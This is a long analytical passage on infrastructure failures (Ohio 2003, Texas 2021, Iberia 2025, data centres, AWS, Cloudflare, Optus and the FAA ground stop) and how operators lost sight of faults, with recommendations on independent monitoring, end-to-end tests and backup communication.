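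The backup server failed because the stalled program had been transferred to it. While both servers were down, screens that normally refreshed every 1 to 3 seconds could take up to 59 seconds. Paper charts kept scrolling, but their pens drew flat lines at the last valid reading, and investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. At 15:08 the IT staff restarted the main server and saw from its diagnostics that everything was running, but they did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back.

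Phone calls gave the operators several chances to discover the problem. AEP called twice about the 14:27 event, and a nuclear plant called three times about its unstable voltage. One operator concluded that it must be "somebody else's problem". The calls were harder to interpret at the time than they seem in a report. For example, a tree-trimming crew reported a fault on the wrong line, and the operators' screen showed that line carrying power. The operators also worked in separate rooms, kept handwritten logs and had never trained for emergencies in a simulator, so nobody put all the information together.

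The regional coordinator, MISO, should have been able to warn FirstEnergy's operators, but its state estimator was not working for most of the afternoon. An analyst corrected bad data at about 13:00, forgot to turn the automatic five-minute runs back on, and went to lunch. When the estimator was restarted, it failed because a line in another coordinator's area had disconnected and MISO's model still counted it as working. The loss of that line had no significant electrical effect on FirstEnergy's grid and contributed to the blackout only by disabling MISO's estimator. The estimator returned to full automatic operation at 16:04, two minutes before the cascade.

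Investigators calculated that disconnecting 1,500 MW of customers around Cleveland and Akron before the Sammis-Star line failed could have prevented the wider blackout, but they thought it might have been too late by 15:46. FirstEnergy had no automatic load shedding and could disconnect few customers remotely, so operators who understood the problem at 15:45 would still have struggled to act on it. They would have had an hour to act if they had learned of the first line's failure at 15:05.

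NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) excludes the alarm failure from its list of causes and attributes the blackout to the decisions of people and organisations instead. This is fair, since FirstEnergy's staff told investigators that the alarms had failed before, and the company did not routinely run contingency analysis. A working alarm would have reported the lost lines but would not have predicted the next overload.

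The automation in the Ohio case was conventional and consisted of SCADA, alarm software, a state estimator and protective relays. The dangerous dependency was between the grid and the grid companies' own computers, so the case is evidence about only one sector.

### The alarm-monitor requirement

NERC has since made the missing alarm compulsory. Under Requirement R4 of *TOP-010-1(i)*, transmission operators and balancing authorities must have an "alarm process monitor" that notifies their system operators when the alarm processor fails. *IRO-018-1(i)* places the same duty on reliability coordinators. TOP-010-1(i) was among NERC's standards in 2024, but its status after that is unclear.

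The monitor for an alarm processor can be a separate system or part of the main one. According to NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard TOP-010-1(i)* (2020), a stalled alarm processor should not also stop the monitor. One way to do this is to have the alarm program send a regular heartbeat signal, because the monitor can then detect a missing signal without any response from the stalled program.

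R4 also rightly requires that the notice reach the operators. FirstEnergy's computers sent notice of the server failures only to the IT staff.

Still, the requirement covers only the alarm processor. It would not have caught the flat lines on FirstEnergy's charts, and it would not reveal that a water company's reservoir reading had frozen because a cell site lost power. NERC's standards also apply only to organisations that run the grid, so a gas or water company could have the same silent failure without violating them.

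### Texas, February 2021: cutting off the fuel supply

The operators in Texas had working alarms and knew they were short of power. They did not know what some of the customers they disconnected were doing for the grid. NERC's *February 2021 Cold Weather Report*, written with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), gives this sequence:

- From about 7 February, gas wells froze, lost power or shut down as a precaution, and gas production fell.
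- At 20:00 on 14 February, demand on ERCOT's grid reached a winter record of 69,871 MW while power plants were failing.
- At 00:15 on 15 February, ERCOT declared an emergency, which let it call on customers who had agreed to reduce their demand.
- At 01:20 it ordered the first 1,000 MW of power cuts, and soon afterwards another 1,000 MW.
- Frequency continued to fall until operators had nine minutes to prevent relays from disconnecting about 17,000 MW of generation, which could have blacked out the whole grid. They ordered more cuts, and the frequency recovered after a little over four minutes below the danger level.
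- By 19:00 the cuts had reached 20,000 MW. They lasted nearly three days.

ERCOT's operators could see the frequency and the lost generation. They decided how much power to cut, and local electricity companies chose which circuits to switch off. Some of those circuits supplied gas wells and processing plants. FERC's presentation of preliminary findings, *February 2021 Cold Weather Grid Operations* (2021), reports that most of the gas production and processing sites surveyed had not been identified as critical or otherwise protected from the cuts.

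A circuit that feeds a gas plant looks much like any other load on a grid display. ERCOT did not expect its power cuts to affect gas production, according to *Final Report Released on February Electric Grid Outages*, an article by the Minnesota utility association MMUA. The article adds that nobody can say how much of the damage the cuts caused, because so many gas sites had never been identified. The missing records had also misled operators during the storm.

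The cuts certainly did not start the gas shortage. According to FERC's preliminary figures, 60% of the gas-fired generating units with fuel problems had already failed, failed to start or reduced their output by 14 February. Weather also brought down power lines to gas sites. Across the wider region the storm hit, freezing equipment caused 44.2% of the generating failures, and gas supply problems caused 27.3%. Perfect knowledge of the gas network would therefore have made the emergency smaller, but probably would not have prevented it.

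Some of the fuel risk came from contracts. Many gas-fired plants had bought gas or pipeline space without a guarantee of delivery, so they could lose their supply while the pipeline was still working. A pressure gauge would not have shown this logical dependency in advance. NERC and FERC recommended that plant owners identify the risks in their contracts and tell grid operators how much capacity they can rely on in cold weather.

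The effects spread beyond gas and electricity. The city of Denton lost its gas supply and had to cut power to nursing homes and water pumping stations. More than 14 million people in cities including Austin, Houston and San Antonio were ordered to boil their water because pipes had broken and power cuts had lowered the water pressure. At least 210 people died. Most of the deaths were connected to the power cuts, including some from medical conditions that the cold made worse.

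NERC and FERC recommended protecting critical gas sites, which Texas now maps, from both manual and automatic power cuts. They wanted to ban the use of these sites for demand response, in which customers reduce their power use at the grid operator's request, because a site could disconnect just when power plants needed its gas. They also recommended more real-time monitoring of gas wells.

The investigators used the US Department of Energy's North American Energy Resilience Model, which combines several kinds of infrastructure, to help them understand how the gas and electricity networks depended on each other. That sort of information could have helped ERCOT's operators choose what to disconnect. The automation during the event consisted mainly of protective relays, and people ordered the power cuts. The investigation's main findings do not mention AI.

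### Spain and Portugal, April 2025: a collapse in seconds

The blackout of 28 April 2025 was Europe's most severe in over 20 years, and its first caused by excessive voltage. ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate. The panel published its final report in March 2026.

Voltage depends heavily on reactive power, which moves back and forth between the grid and its equipment without doing useful work. Supplying reactive power raises the voltage, and absorbing it lowers the voltage. Long power lines supply it when they carry little load, so operators need enough equipment on the grid to absorb the excess.

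The times below come from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), the panel's presentation, and, for the oscillations, heise online's *Blackout on the Iberian Peninsula*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:08 | Power and voltage swing back and forth because of a faulty inverter control |
| 12:19 to 12:22 | A second oscillation affects the wider European grid |
| After 12:22 | Operators reduce exports to France and connect more lines in southern Spain |
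| 12:32:57 | 355 MW of generation disconnects in Granada |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects in Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 | Another 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Frequency falls, and the peninsula loses step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France and Morocco disconnect |

The operators saw the oscillations and followed the procedure that the Spanish and French grid companies had agreed on. One step, according to the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica (2025), was to hold the flow on a direct-current link to France constant. The measures worked, but they also left power lines more lightly loaded, which raised the voltage, though it stayed within its permitted range at first.

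Spain controls excess voltage partly with shunt reactors, large coils that absorb reactive power. Operators switch them by hand. They had disconnected some during the oscillations, when voltage was low, and at 12:32 only about 58% of the country's reactor capacity was connected. They did not have time to connect the rest.

Several conventional power stations did not absorb as much reactive power as Spanish rules required. The rules did not specify how quickly the stations had to respond, and there was no financial penalty for falling short. According to pv magazine, the final report found that operators had no real-time display comparing the reactive power the grid needed with what generators were providing.

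Many wind and solar plants made the problem worse by following their normal settings. They had a fixed power factor, so the reactive power they absorbed, Q, stayed in proportion to the active power they produced, P:

Q = kP

Suppose a solar plant has k = 0.2. When it produces 500 MW, it absorbs 100 megavars of reactive power. If its output falls to 200 MW, it absorbs only 40 megavars, and the other 60 stay on the grid and raise the voltage. This happens even if the voltage is already too high, because the equation does not include voltage.

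Rising voltage also disconnected home solar panels and other units below 1 MW. The investigators had to estimate how much generation this removed, and their evidence included a report from one inverter manufacturer. Transmission operators don't meter each rooftop, so when solar panels disconnect and the houses draw more power from the grid, the lost generation looks like rising demand on the operator's screen. In this case, the change in flows reduced the load on some lines, which raised the voltage further.

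Spain's usual upper voltage limit on its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid was 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal. The Spanish limit left little margin before generators disconnected to prevent damage. *Informe final sobre el apagón del 28-04-2025 en España y Portugal (ENTSO-E)* (2026), which reproduces part of the final report, says that Spanish voltage was more than 10% above nominal for 16 seconds. Europe's incident classification scale counts high voltage as a violation only after 30 seconds. An alarm with the same delay would not have sounded before the grid collapsed.

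Automatic load shedding operated, but it was the wrong response to high voltage. Disconnecting customers helps when there is too little generation, but when voltage is too high, it can push the voltage higher by reducing the load on power lines. According to the final report, as quoted in UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout*, more inertia, the tendency of heavy spinning generators to resist changes in frequency, would not have kept the peninsula synchronized with Europe either.

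*Six months after the Iberian blackout*, in Modern Power Systems, reports that the investigating panel had difficulty getting good data from several Spanish distribution and generating companies. Digital Substation reports that there were also too few phasor measurement units, which take many synchronised readings a second, to reconstruct the oscillations fully. Operators could hardly have had a complete picture at 12:32, since experts could not recover one with months to work.

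The automation that disconnected generation and customers followed fixed settings. In its presentation, the panel does not list an AI system among the causes.

### Mobile phones and ambulances after the blackout

Cell sites with batteries kept working after 12:33, and mobile coverage in both countries shrank during the afternoon as the batteries ran down. Restoring the grid took much longer than a typical battery lasts. By 15:30, eight areas of Spain were running on power stations that can start without outside electricity, according to Power Peak Digest. The Portuguese transmission grid was fully restored at 00:22 and the Spanish one at 04:00.

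A cell site with the 4-hour battery from the earlier example would have failed at 16:33. If it was among the last in Spain to regain power, it would have been off for more than 11 hours.

Emergency medical services depend on mobile networks. A hospital with generators can keep treating patients during a power cut, but people without a signal cannot call an ambulance, and dispatchers may lose contact with crews who use public mobile phones. Batteries in home medical equipment may run out in the same hours as those at cell sites, so the need for ambulances can rise when people are unable to call one.

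The expert panel investigated the electrical system, and its presentation does not measure the effects on phones or ambulances. Its recommendations on restoration do cover communication. Grid operators might restore the area around a hospital or dispatch centre earlier if they knew how long the cell sites there could last without grid power.

### Data centres, 2024 to 2026: load that disappears

In the other cases, customers lost power because the grid failed or operators disconnected them. Large data centres have caused trouble by disconnecting themselves from a grid that was still working.

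When an ordinary fault occurs, such as a tree touching a power line, relays disconnect the line in a fraction of a second, but voltage still dips across the surrounding area. A data centre's uninterruptible power supply, a battery system that protects the servers, detects the dip and takes over. The servers keep running, but the site stops drawing power from the grid. If many sites have similar settings, they may all switch to battery power at once.

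In July 2024, repeated faults on one power line in the eastern United States led data centres to drop about 1,500 MW of demand within a minute and a half. Some sites count voltage dips and, after several in a row, stay on backup power until staff reconnect them by hand. Cooling equipment and backup generators have their own controls. According to EEPower, all of these controls can remove or restore demand faster than planning models and operating procedures may allow for.

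For the cloud company, this is a success because its customers notice nothing. The grid operator sees hundreds of megawatts of demand disappear without a command and cannot tell from the load reading whether it will return in ten seconds or several hours.

On 4 May 2026, NERC issued *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control* (2026), an alert at Level 3, the highest of its three levels. According to Climate Solutions Law's *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments* (2026), it was the third Level 3 alert in NERC's history and followed unexpected disconnections in both the eastern and Texas grids. Responses to an earlier alert had shown that grid organisations generally lacked adequate procedures for computational loads.

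The data that NERC wants planners to collect gives a good idea of what grid operators have been unable to see.

| Information about the data centre | What it would tell the grid operator |
|---|---|
| Battery system settings | Whether a brief voltage dip will remove the load |
| Voltage and timing for reconnection | When the load may return |
| Fastest rise and fall in demand | Whether power plants can keep up |
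| Shares of computing and other load, such as cooling | How the site will react to a disturbance |
| On-site generation | When the site may switch to its own supply |
| Purpose, such as AI training or storage | What pattern of demand to expect |

The alert contains seven "Essential Actions". Under the first, planners should collect this data and model computing loads separately from other industry. Under the second, they should study which faults could remove a lot of computing load at once, add these faults to their contingency files and tell the balancing authorities how much load is at risk. Under the third, a site should be reviewed again if it grows, changes its settings or switches to a very different use.

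Action 4 covers testing before a site goes into service. Where possible, the grid company should raise and lower the voltage by 10% with the computing equipment running. Both sides should then check that they hold the same SCADA data and diagrams, the kind of record that was missing in Texas. Action 5 is meant to keep computing load connected during ordinary faults, partly by improving the customer's equipment. Action 6 is to install recorders that capture what a site does during a disturbance.

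Under Action 7, operators should set up communication with data centres to improve their situational awareness, and send instructions by voice, SCADA or other means to prevent emergencies. This would help on a hot afternoon when the grid is short of power, but much less during a voltage dip. NERC's *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) says that the load reductions and oscillations happen within seconds and leave little or no room for a real-time response.

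The seven actions are voluntary, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them, but they had to acknowledge the alert by 11 May and answer questions about their practices by 3 August. Most of the 33 questions are multiple choice, according to Morgan Lewis' *NERC Alert Moves Data Centers from Emerging Risks to Planning Obligations* (2026). In a document on the draft, NERC (2026) said that companies would not have to submit data. The answers will therefore be companies' own accounts of their practices, which are weaker evidence than recordings of how data centres behave.

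NERC planned to write binding standards by the end of 2026, and they could take effect in 2027 if FERC approves them, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*. NERC also wants to register large computing loads directly. Its draft criteria cover sites of at least 20 MW that connect at 60 kV or above and have more than 1 MW of computing equipment.

AI is involved here mainly as a user of electricity. Training a large model can make a site's demand swing sharply, because thousands of chips work and pause together. But NERC's definition of computational load also includes cryptocurrency mining and traditional data centres. The controls that disconnect a site are ordinary battery systems and protective devices, which would react to a voltage dip in the same way whatever the servers were doing.

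### How much time operators had

Better information during an event helps a person only if

time available > time to notice + time to decide + time to act

The cases differ enormously on the left-hand side.

| Situation | Time available | When better information could have helped |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio, after the first major line failed | About 60 minutes | During the event |
| Texas, falling frequency | 9 minutes | Before the event, when companies listed critical circuits |
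| Texas, gas sites without power | Nearly 3 days | Before and during the event |
| Iberia, after the first oscillation | About 30 minutes | Before the generators disconnected |
| Iberia, after the first large disconnection | 24 seconds | Too late for manual action |
| Data centres, after a voltage dip | Seconds | Before the event, in studies and settings |

In Spain, 19 seconds separated the first two large disconnections. The refinery and pipeline professionals in the Louisiana alarm experiments took about that long to handle a single alarm when they had no other work. A Spanish operator would also have had to work out that the voltage was the problem, choose a reactor and switch it on. Even a perfect display at 12:33 would have shown the operators the collapse too late for them to stop it.

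In the preceding half hour, however, operators might have connected more reactors while the voltage was still within limits if they had seen that generators were absorbing too little reactive power. This is less certain than the Ohio case, because connecting too many reactors during an oscillation could have pushed the voltage too low. The recommendations that Enlit World describes include enough fast-acting equipment to absorb rapid voltage changes and alarm settings that take account of them.

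Enlit World also reports a recommendation on activating reactors automatically. A controller could do this without AI by connecting a reactor whenever the voltage stays above a set level for a second or two. The operators' work would then come earlier, since they would need to know before anything went wrong whether the controller was switched on and how much reactor capacity it had left.

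## Case reports from communications networks and cloud services

Grid operators need a working communications network to check whether an automatic reactor controller is switched on. Staff in the network companies' own control rooms can also lose sight of a fault, because their tools need the network that has failed. Four outages between September 2025 and November 2026 left enough records to follow in detail. Many of these records come from the companies involved, which know their systems best but also have an interest in reassuring customers.

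### A database loses its address

Amazon Web Services (AWS) rents out computing power and software from data centres around the world. Many programs store their data in DynamoDB, an AWS database. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What caused the large AWS outage?* attributes the database's popularity partly to its reliability, and adds that many of AWS's own services depend on it. Late on 19 October 2025, programs could not find DynamoDB in AWS's Northern Virginia region.

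Programs find a service through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a name into the numerical addresses of working machines. A service as large as DynamoDB has hundreds of thousands of DNS records, so AWS updates them with software, which it describes in *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan of which machines should receive traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, apply the plans independently, so the updates continue if one copy fails.

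The fault required unlucky timing. With invented plan numbers, it happened like this:

1. One Enactor picks up plan 101, checks that it is newer than the plan in force and starts updating addresses. Unusual delays slow it down.
2. The Planner keeps writing plans. A second Enactor picks up plan 120 and quickly applies it everywhere.
3. The slow Enactor reaches DynamoDB's main address and replaces plan 120 with plan 101. Its check is now out of date, and it does not check again.
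4. The second Enactor tidies up by deleting plans much older than 120. It deletes plan 101, which is now in use, and the address record becomes empty.
5. The missing plan leaves the system in an inconsistent state, so no Enactor can apply a new one and people have to repair the record.

Having several Enactors protected AWS against the failure of one, but it also allowed two of them to collide.

Engineers traced the trouble to DNS within 50 minutes and restored the record at 02:25 Pacific time. Other services kept failing for almost 12 more hours.

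| Pacific time | What failed | Why |
|---|---|---|
| From 23:48 | New connections to DynamoDB | The address record was empty |
| 02:25 to 05:28 | Starting new virtual servers, although DynamoDB was back | A management system had lost touch with its machines and could not catch up |
| From 05:28 | Network connections of some new servers | Their settings were waiting in a long queue |
| From 05:30 | Some load balancers, which share traffic among servers | Health checks rejected healthy servers whose settings had not arrived |

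The management system used DynamoDB to check in with every physical machine every few minutes. DynamoDB came back at 02:25, but so many machines then needed attention that requests expired before the system could finish them and rejoined the queue. Anyone watching only the original fault would have thought the outage was over. AWS had no established procedure for this backlog, and at 04:14 its engineers reduced the incoming work and began restarting parts of the system.

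The outage also affected tools that people needed to respond to it. Engineers had to repair some of their internal tools, which they did by 01:15, before they could continue the recovery. Customers could not open a support case until 02:40. The AWS support site moved to another region as planned. AWS had also designed the site to skip an account check if it failed to respond, but this time the check returned wrong results, which locked out legitimate customers.

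Call centres that ran on Amazon Connect also had problems. Callers heard busy tones or silence, some agents could not sign in, and managers' dashboards showed out-of-date information. AWS's report covers only its own services, but a failure like this could also mislead operators in other sectors. If a water company takes reports of burst pipes through such a call centre, its staff could wrongly conclude from the lack of calls that no pipes had burst.

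Renting servers in another region did not always help. Some users of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any region for an hour and a half, because a defect sent one request to Northern Virginia. The request tracing described earlier would probably have recorded that link, but somebody would have had to look for it.

AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix them. It is also limiting how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail. The limit may sometimes keep a broken server in use, but it should prevent faulty health checks from removing most of the healthy servers.

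### Why Cloudflare suspected an attack

Cloudflare's network sits between websites and their visitors, delivering pages and filtering out attacks. A machine-learning model scores how likely each request is to come from a bot (an automated program). The model depends on a file listing the traits, or features, it uses. Software generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to every machine in the network.

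On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare filled a model's feature file with duplicate entries. The model normally used about 60 features, and the software had a limit of 200 (Cloudflare, 2025). The new file exceeded the limit, and the software that routes traffic crashed.

The failure came and went because engineers were updating the database in stages, and only the updated parts produced bad files. With half of the database updated, each new file would have had roughly an even chance of being good, so the network could recover for five minutes and then fail again. Staff would probably have connected a steady failure with a recent change, but internal errors rarely come and go like this, and they suspected an attack. Cloudflare's public status page then went down too, by coincidence. Because it ran entirely on other companies' equipment, its failure made it look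 as if someone was attacking both the page and the network.

An automated test detected the problem at 11:31 UTC, three minutes after customers' traffic began to fail. Staff first noticed slow responses from Workers KV, a data store, and tried to relieve the store by limiting accounts and redirecting traffic. They were not confident that the file was the trigger until 13:37, and they sent out a correct file at 14:30.

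ThousandEyes (2025), a network monitoring vendor, could see from outside that servers were reachable but returning errors. This was evidence against a broken connection, but it could not rule out an attack, because a server overloaded by an attack may also return errors.

The outage also locked many customers out of the tools they might have used to respond. The dashboard for changing Cloudflare settings mostly kept running, but its login page relied on Turnstile, Cloudflare's test for human visitors, which had failed. Access, another Cloudflare product, controls who can sign in to a company's internal systems. It rejected most new sign-ins but let people who were already signed in continue. If a utility had used Access for its maintenance software, the technician on duty might have noticed nothing, while a colleague called in to help could not have signed in.

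Customers on an older version of the routing software saw no errors, but all their traffic got a bot score of zero, so websites that blocked bots turned away ordinary visitors. For an operator, this is in some ways worse than a crash, because other software may act on the wrong score before anyone notices it. The fault was in the machine-learning model's input file, not in what the model had learned, and the customers' blocking rules were ordinary automation.

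### Optus and the emergency calls that failed

Shortly after midnight on 18 September 2025, Nokia engineers were upgrading firewalls for Optus, Australia's second-largest telecommunications company. They isolated one firewall without diverting its traffic. The network automatically rerouted ordinary calls but not emergency calls to Triple Zero (000), the number Australians use to reach the police, fire brigade or ambulance.

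The Optus outage lasted almost 14 hours. *‘Mistakes, gaps’ during deadly Optus triple-zero outage* (Michael West Media, 2025) reports that 455 of 605 emergency calls failed in that time. According to Information Age, the outage was initially linked to four deaths, later revised to two. Optus's board commissioned an independent review by Kerry Schott and published it that December.

Optus took about 13 hours to realise that emergency calls were failing, Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure*. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025) lists the warnings that Schott found. Optus's and Nokia's systems each raised an alert during the upgrade. Nokia's engineers assumed theirs was a false alarm caused by the work. Optus's engineers asked Nokia whether the alert was related to the upgrade, but nobody investigated further. The engineers who checked the upgrade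 afterwards did not notice that more calls were failing.

Optus did monitor emergency calls, but only as a national total. An invented example shows how much that can hide. Suppose ten regions each make 40 emergency calls an hour, and 5% of calls normally fail because of weak signals or callers hanging up. If the failure rate in one region jumps to 75%, then

national failure rate = (9 × 2 + 30) / 400 = 12%

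An alarm set at 15% would not go off while three-quarters of the calls in that region failed. Regional alarms would catch this, but they would also go off by chance more often, especially at night, because each would count fewer calls.

Schott found it "astounding" that staff could overlook alerts because of ongoing work. Surfing Complexity, a blog about software failures, objects that such alerts are often ambiguous and that the review judges the engineers with hindsight. It notes that the engineer isolated the firewall out of caution, a step not taken in the six previous upgrades of that type. The objection is fair, and it strengthens the case for better displays, because a chart of failed emergency calls in Western Australia would have been much less ambiguous than an alert about a firewall under repair.

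Phones are supposed to switch to a rival network for an emergency call if their own cannot carry it. Many did not, and TelSoc reports that the review did not fully resolve this problem. One possible cause is a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect. Optus had cut it from 600 seconds to 10 because one model of phone was failing to reach Triple Zero. The review found no other significant difference in how Optus and its rivals handled emergency calls, and Optus has since restored the old setting.

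Ambulance dispatchers depended on Optus to tell them about the failure, because on their own screens a call that never arrived looked the same as no emergency. Vercoe reports in *Optus criticised for failures in fatal emergency call outage* that the review criticised delays in notifying emergency services, regulators and the government. The contact details also needed updating, and four days after the outage Optus (2025) promised in an email to the communications department to add an address to its database.

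A review of a 2023 Optus outage had already recommended a Triple Zero custodian with end-to-end oversight, according to Australia's Department of Infrastructure. The Triple Zero Custodian Steering Committee (2024) proposed a model for this role ten months before the calls failed. In July 2026 the telecommunications regulator, ACMA, took Optus Mobile to court. ACMA (2026) alleges that the company breached two legal obligations on 1,005 occasions.

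### Routers and radar

On Friday 13 November 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) halted departures nationwide from about 15:30 to 20:15 Eastern time. Air traffic controllers had reported intermittent radar and communications signals on both primary and backup lines, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FAA leader faces Congress as contractor says incompatible routers caused nationwide ground stop* (2026). The problem affected 17 of the 22 en-route centres, which direct planes at high altitude, and several facilities that handle aircraft near airports.

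The network connects more than 4,400 FAA sites, and a contractor, L3Harris, owns and operates the equipment. The FAA said older equipment became unstable when it received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds. MeriTalk reports that two sites were involved. L3Harris was working at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, and had replaced equipment at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, about three weeks earlier. Cutting off both sites stabilised the network. As a precaution, the FAA also disabled a broadcasting function on about 60 similar routers.

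Some radios and radar feeds kept working throughout. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide* reports that nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the stop began and that controllers brought them down safely. Stopping departures was a sensible response to a fault nobody yet understood, because it reduced the traffic that depended on the unreliable data. It also led to more than 18,000 cancelled flights over three days.

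The cause is still in dispute. FAA Administrator Bryan Bedford and Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy testified to Congress on 1 and 2 December.

| Question | Officials | L3Harris |
|---|---|---|
| What caused the flood of messages? | Bedford: a bad installation on a faulty fibre line. Duffy: a wrongly configured router | Two incompatible types of router, with a recent change from copper to fibre making matters worse |
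| Has the FAA seen the network logs? | Duffy: the company has not handed them over | FAA officials have had full access since 14 November |

Bedford gave the most detailed account, quoted in FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. A technician had failed to install the El Dorado router on 21 October and tried again on 13 November, unaware of the fault in the fibre. He forced the change through, and the resulting traffic spread over a backup copper line. L3Harris says it has asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, but the manufacturer's parent company said on 1 December that it had received no request, according to Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide*.

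The two accounts may be consistent, because a faulty line and a forced installation could have exposed an incompatibility that earlier work had not. Bedford's account rests on a preliminary analysis, and the FAA has been unable to interview the technician. Both sides also have money at stake. L3Harris earns roughly $1 billion from maintaining the network, and Duffy wants $50 billion from Congress to modernise air traffic control. Duffy has asked his department's inspector general to investigate.

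Duffy also explained why the work took place on a busy Friday afternoon. KSL's *Duffy says better oversight of contractors needed to prevent air traffic control system disruptions* quotes him as saying that the department had thought of El Dorado as "a very remote location" with little or no effect on national airspace. A dependency map could easily have supported this mistake, because it would have shown which services needed El Dorado, and there may have been few. But El Dorado's router endangered old equipment across the country. Maintenance planners therefore need to know what a site can send into a network as well as who relies on it.

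The same network had failed in a similar way in 2009. According to eWeek's *FAA Issues Post-Mortem Report on Flight-Plan System Failure*, the outage began eight minutes after a router installation, and the FAA called the network's operations centre. Alarms on overloaded processors had not triggered alerts. Engineers checked a sample of routers, found nothing unusual and did not at first suspect the real problem. Almost four hours passed before a technician removed the router card and service returned.

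L3Harris (2025) put the network's reliability at 99.99971%, or about a minute and a half of lost service a year. The figure is an average over more than 29,000 separate services, so even if it is correct, it does not show how many might fail together.

Days before the ground stop, the FAA had introduced an AI-powered traffic management system called SMART at all 22 en-route centres, which led to speculation online. The FAA said SMART had nothing to do with the instability, according to The Blaze's *You’ll never guess what caused the biggest FAA ground stop since 9/11* (2026). None of the accounts of the four outages identifies a decision by a learned AI system as a cause.

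### Monitoring that does not share the fault

Monitoring can depend on a network in several ways. It may send its readings over that network, run on the same servers or require the same login. A short calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a monitor misses 1% of outages through its own faults, and 20% of outages disable it because it shares a component with the network. The share it misses is

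0.2 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 20.8%

Making the monitor ten times more reliable would reduce this only to 20.08%. Moving it off the shared component would reduce it to 1%.

Independent monitoring costs money and requires trust between companies. According to The Straits Times' *L3Harris refuses to turn over logs from November ground stop issue*, Duffy called L3Harris's monitoring equipment wholly insufficient and said the FAA would bring in another company to watch the network. MeriTalk's *Duffy Seeks Probe of FAA Contractor After Nationwide Ground Stop* reports that he mentioned AT&T, Lumen and Verizon as candidates. The company would need access to the network's data, which the FAA and L3Harris are already arguing about. It would also gain detailed knowledge of the system that attackers would want.

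More monitoring can make an outage worse. Cloudflare's debugging tools automatically added information to each unexpected error, and during the outage there were so many errors that this work slowed the remaining traffic. An independent signal can also mislead people, as Cloudflare's status page did. A wrong warning wastes some of an operator's time, but AWS's health checks did more direct harm because they could remove servers from service automatically. A monitor that can disconnect equipment needs a limit on how much it may disconnect at once.

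### Testing the service itself

An end-to-end test uses a service as a customer would. At Optus, such a test would have been a call to Triple Zero from a phone in each affected area, which would have exposed the failure whatever the firewall's status light showed. Optus has since introduced more automated call tests and a team that monitors emergency calls, according to iTnews' *Singtel open to selling "meaningful minority stake" in Optus*. Customer service staff can now raise concerns directly with that team.

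Suppose a test phone calls every five minutes, or 288 times a day, and 1% of its calls fail by chance. An alarm after every failed call would give about three false alarms a day. Requiring two failures in a row would cut this to about one a month. If three-quarters of calls then started to fail, the stricter alarm would still sound within half an hour about 95% of the time, compared with the 13 hours Optus took to detect its failure.

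This assumes that calls fail at random. The Optus outage affected customers whose calls normally went through the isolated firewall, so test calls from a phone on another path might all have connected. Optus would need several test phones in each area, and five phones would make 1,440 calls a day.

If test calls reach the people who answer Triple Zero, they take up time that real callers need. If they end at a recorded message, the last step goes untested. Australian rules also tell companies to minimise non-emergency calls, and Surfing Complexity notes that Schott's advice for customers to test their own phones contradicts this.

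Control rooms in different sectors could test their links in a similar way. Once a shift, a water company could send the grid operator a false reservoir level agreed in advance, such as 1,234 cubic metres. If the number did not appear on the grid operator's screen, both operators would know that the link was broken, even if the usual heartbeat signal was still arriving. A person or an automatic controller could mistake the test value for a real one, so the software would have to label it and keep it out of any control decision.

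### A way to talk that survives

Out-of-band communication uses a channel that does not rely on the affected network. A control room might use a satellite phone or a private radio link. Mobile phones are a poor choice during a power cut. In the Iberian blackout, for example, coverage shrank within hours.

A backup channel can look separate from the main system and still share something important with it. AWS's support site was in another region, but its account check was not working properly. Cloudflare's dashboard was mostly running, but few people could log in. The FAA's backup copper line was a separate cable, yet by Bedford's account it carried the flood. Companies therefore need to test a backup with the main system switched off, including the login, though such a test can interrupt service if the backup fails.

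Attackers can also use a backup access route, so companies have to protect accounts and equipment that their staff rarely use. But staff who have no planned backup may improvise one. After the Cloudflare outage, Krebs on Security (2025) published questions for affected companies, including who had approved emergency routing changes and whether people had moved work to personal devices. Some of these changes could remain in place long after the outage.

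Contact lists go out of date, as Optus's email about its database suggests. A weekly call between a telephone company and an ambulance service would take a few minutes and would show whether the number still worked and whether the person who answered knew what to do with a warning.

The companies also have to decide how soon to send a warning. An early warning will sometimes be wrong, but a dispatcher or a grid operator can switch to a backup without knowing the cause of a failure. Cloudflare's staff opened an incident call at 11:35, two hours before they were confident about what had gone wrong.
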